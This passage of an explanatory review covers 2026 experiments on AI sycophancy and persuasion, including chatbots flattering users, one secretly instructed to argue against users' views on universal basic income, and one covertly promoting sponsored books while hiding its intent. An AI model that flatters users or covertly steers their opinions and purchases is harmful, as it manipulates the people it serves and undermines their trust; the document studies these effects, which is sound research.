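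People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their contact with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with others. It is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the satisfaction question was in the weekly surveys and the group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys.

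Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by others than by their chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The 41% figure is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups because the researchers did not vary the gap separately from everything else about the chatbot.

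A separate experiment with 592 people gives the explanation some support. Participants discussed a problem once with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem would take slightly more effort, and they were more inclined to feel that they had already talked it through enough.

The three-week experiment also helps show whether people were discovering a taste they already had or acquiring a new one. Their ratings of the conversations should rise over time only if they were acquiring it. Most ratings, including how good people felt afterwards, stayed flat or fell slightly. Only the feeling of being understood rose, and it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations. This suggests that discovery explains most of the shift but perhaps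 not all of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Extra sycophancy put off Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, but the standard chatbot in that study was already sycophantic, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed the agreement from their neutral one.

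### Being told one is right

Agreement can also affect how people treat someone they have fallen out with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, or to disapprove of them.

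The table shows how people who received the sycophantic replies differed from those who received the critical ones.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, human-like or machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

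Repairing the relationship meant actions such as apologising or changing one's behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Labelling the reply as human or AI made no significant difference to either outcome in the table, although people trusted the supposed human more.

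The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair on seven-point scales. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, where opinions could change. People may hold firmer views about more serious conflicts, such as a divorce.

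Participants changed their judgement of who was at fault, and this probably made them less willing to apologise. This is a changed belief about one dispute, and it does not show that anyone came to value reconciliation less in general. But participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore reward replies that left users less ready to apologise.

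Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, so agreement may have a smaller effect than the figures suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a further experiment with 1,099 people who discussed conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view.

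## Eight weeks of covert political steering

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that, unlike a sycophantic one, argued against its users' existing views. It did this without telling them, a sentence or two at a time. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and AI.

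### A chatbot with a private instruction

Velez and colleagues emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. People used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of basic income.
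- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot was the same but had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people also used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had a single conversation with a chatbot that plainly set out to change their mind about basic income.

Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot brought up basic income only when a conversation touched on a subject such as work, taxes or poverty. It mentioned the idea in passing, at most once per conversation, and added a sentence or two for or against it. It argued against basic income to supporters and for it to opponents, with the side chosen at random for people who were neutral.

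The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot raised the topic in only 3.4% of them, or about two per person. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income.

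In the final survey, participants rated three statements about guaranteed incomes on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an index. One statement proposed paying every adult citizen about $1,500 a month. Everyone rated the statements before and after a short chat, which was about autumn for the covert and control groups. The table shows how far people moved towards the chatbot's side, compared with people who had not been exposed to persuasion.

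| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Index, in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on the index barely passes the preregistered one-sided significance test. The 1-point change in support is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

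The comparison favours the open conversation because people gave their opinions minutes after it ended, but usually days or weeks after the last covert mention. Velez and colleagues cancelled another survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Low exposure partly explains the small overall effect. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instruction affected only the people it reached, its average effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

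The experiment provides little evidence about whether more exposure would have changed opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. But if every such conversation had the same effect, the extra one would add only about 0.03 standard deviations. The margin of error for the whole sample is already that large, so the researchers probably couldn't have detected the difference.

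The time between the argument and the survey also matters. About a quarter of respondents had given the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, receiving a persuasive argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is tentative because the researchers selected the group afterwards and its members may have been unusually interested in economics.

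A second explanation is that the arguments were too weak, although the models were capable of better ones. In a trial before launch, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven it tested. But the hidden instruction kept the chatbot brief. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Arguments against basic income also often began by conceding its benefits. These arguments moved supporters by only 0.022 standard deviations, while arguments in favour moved opponents by 0.057, even though supporters were easier to persuade in the open conversation. But arguments against were also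 rarer, so the hedging may not explain the difference.

The third explanation, that people resist influence slipped into a conversation about something else, has the least support. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). But the open conversation raised that feeling by 1.55 standard deviations and still worked far better, so noticing an attempt at persuasion does not by itself stop it from working.

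Covert influence can also work well when it concerns the subject a person came to discuss. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects on mental health to a random half of them, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations that week and 0.10 three weeks later, but only by a statistically insignificant 0.03 by nine weeks.

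*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found the same with shopping. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was told to promote them, but not told to hide its intent, 61.2% did. When it was told to do both, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias.

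The basic income experiment can therefore distinguish failing to reach people from failing to convince them, and both happened. It cannot show why the arguments that reached people failed, because they were short, irrelevant to the user's question, and often seen days before the survey. A new experiment could separate these causes by independently varying the argument's length and relevance and surveying everyone after the same delay.

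### Persuasion by volume

Other research gives reason to think that length matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people competed to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional charity canvassers and 8.2 points more than members of the public.

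The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, better than the number of accurate claims did. Because the limits changed both length and speed, the experiment does not show which mattered more. But even the restricted AI wrote about 55 words in each of about six replies, whereas the covert chatbot had about 54 words in total.

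The AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate money. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about the charity Save the Children gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked about something neutral. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversation, the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain or build up such effects. The basic income experiment comes closest to such a test. Its weekly surveys showed no build-up, but most people had encountered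 the argument too few times for that result to be conclusive.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion this strong is not visible outside studies. Part of the reason may be that AI systems have few opportunities to persuade people about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

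### Tailoring the argument to the person

A chatbot that knows its user well might need fewer words to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalised the arguments in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons in some models' instructions. They trained others on persuasive conversations labelled with each participant's opinion, reasons, and facts such as age and party. They also used a reward model that picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind, based on the same information.

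| Change to the AI | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising to the user, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o rather than an older one | 3.50 |

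Hackenburg and colleagues report that a conversation without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personalisation made conversations about 5% more effective, and no method of personalisation added more than a point.

The reward model in the fourth row picks replies as Chai's did, but scores them on how likely they are to change a person's mind. Researchers have rarely made influence over real people an explicit training target. The method worked without any information about the individual, but slightly lowered the share of the chatbot's claims that were accurate. With leading commercial models, it added only 0.63 points.

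Smaller studies of personalisation have had mixed results. Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailored political messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. Matz and colleagues, as summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile had more influence, measured by how persuasive people found them and how much they would pay or donate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones. A system that models its users inaccurately may therefore persuade them less than one that sends everyone the same message.

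These experiments mostly gave the AI demographic facts, personality scores or a stated opinion, and none gave it months of conversation about a person's fears or needs.

### From a policy opinion to tastes and habits

Support for basic income depends heavily on people's beliefs, for example about whether it would stop people working. A chatbot can try to change those beliefs only by making claims. But someone can acquire a taste for a kind of music, or for confiding in a machine, without hearing any argument for it. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, the shift towards AI for personal matters probably came from the experience of being listened to.

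A chatbot can bring up basic income only when the conversation gives it an opening, but it can be warm or agreeable in every reply. Similarly, a feed can show political posts all day, and X's algorithmic feed moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. A lack of openings limited the covert persuasion, but that doesn't mean a chatbot's manner has little effect on its users.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause,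 while signing rose mainly among those who already did. A chatbot could therefore barely change anyone's view of basic income but still affect whether supporters of the policy act on their view. Velez and colleagues did not measure this.

The book experiment comes closer to measuring tastes, but it covers one choice in one session. People who had chosen under persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and most of those who kept it stuck with that decision after learning about the sponsorship. They may have found a book they would enjoy. Salvi and colleagues did not test whether anyone's taste in books had changed.

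In the basic income experiment, the researchers told the chatbot what to argue and which side to take with each user. The experiment therefore tests whether slow, covert influence changes people, not whether training on engagement would produce such influence. That training would give a system no incentive to steer views on basic income unless people who changed their minds about it used the system more. It might also produce stronger methods than the researchers used. They wrote the hidden instruction with an automated search, but the search favored wording that raised the topic often and naturally, without measuring whether it changed anyone's mind.

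Training on approval might even discourage open political persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention basic income covertly and generated a second reply to each under the open instruction. A reward model trained on people's preferences between answers scored the covert reply higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply also mentioned basic income.
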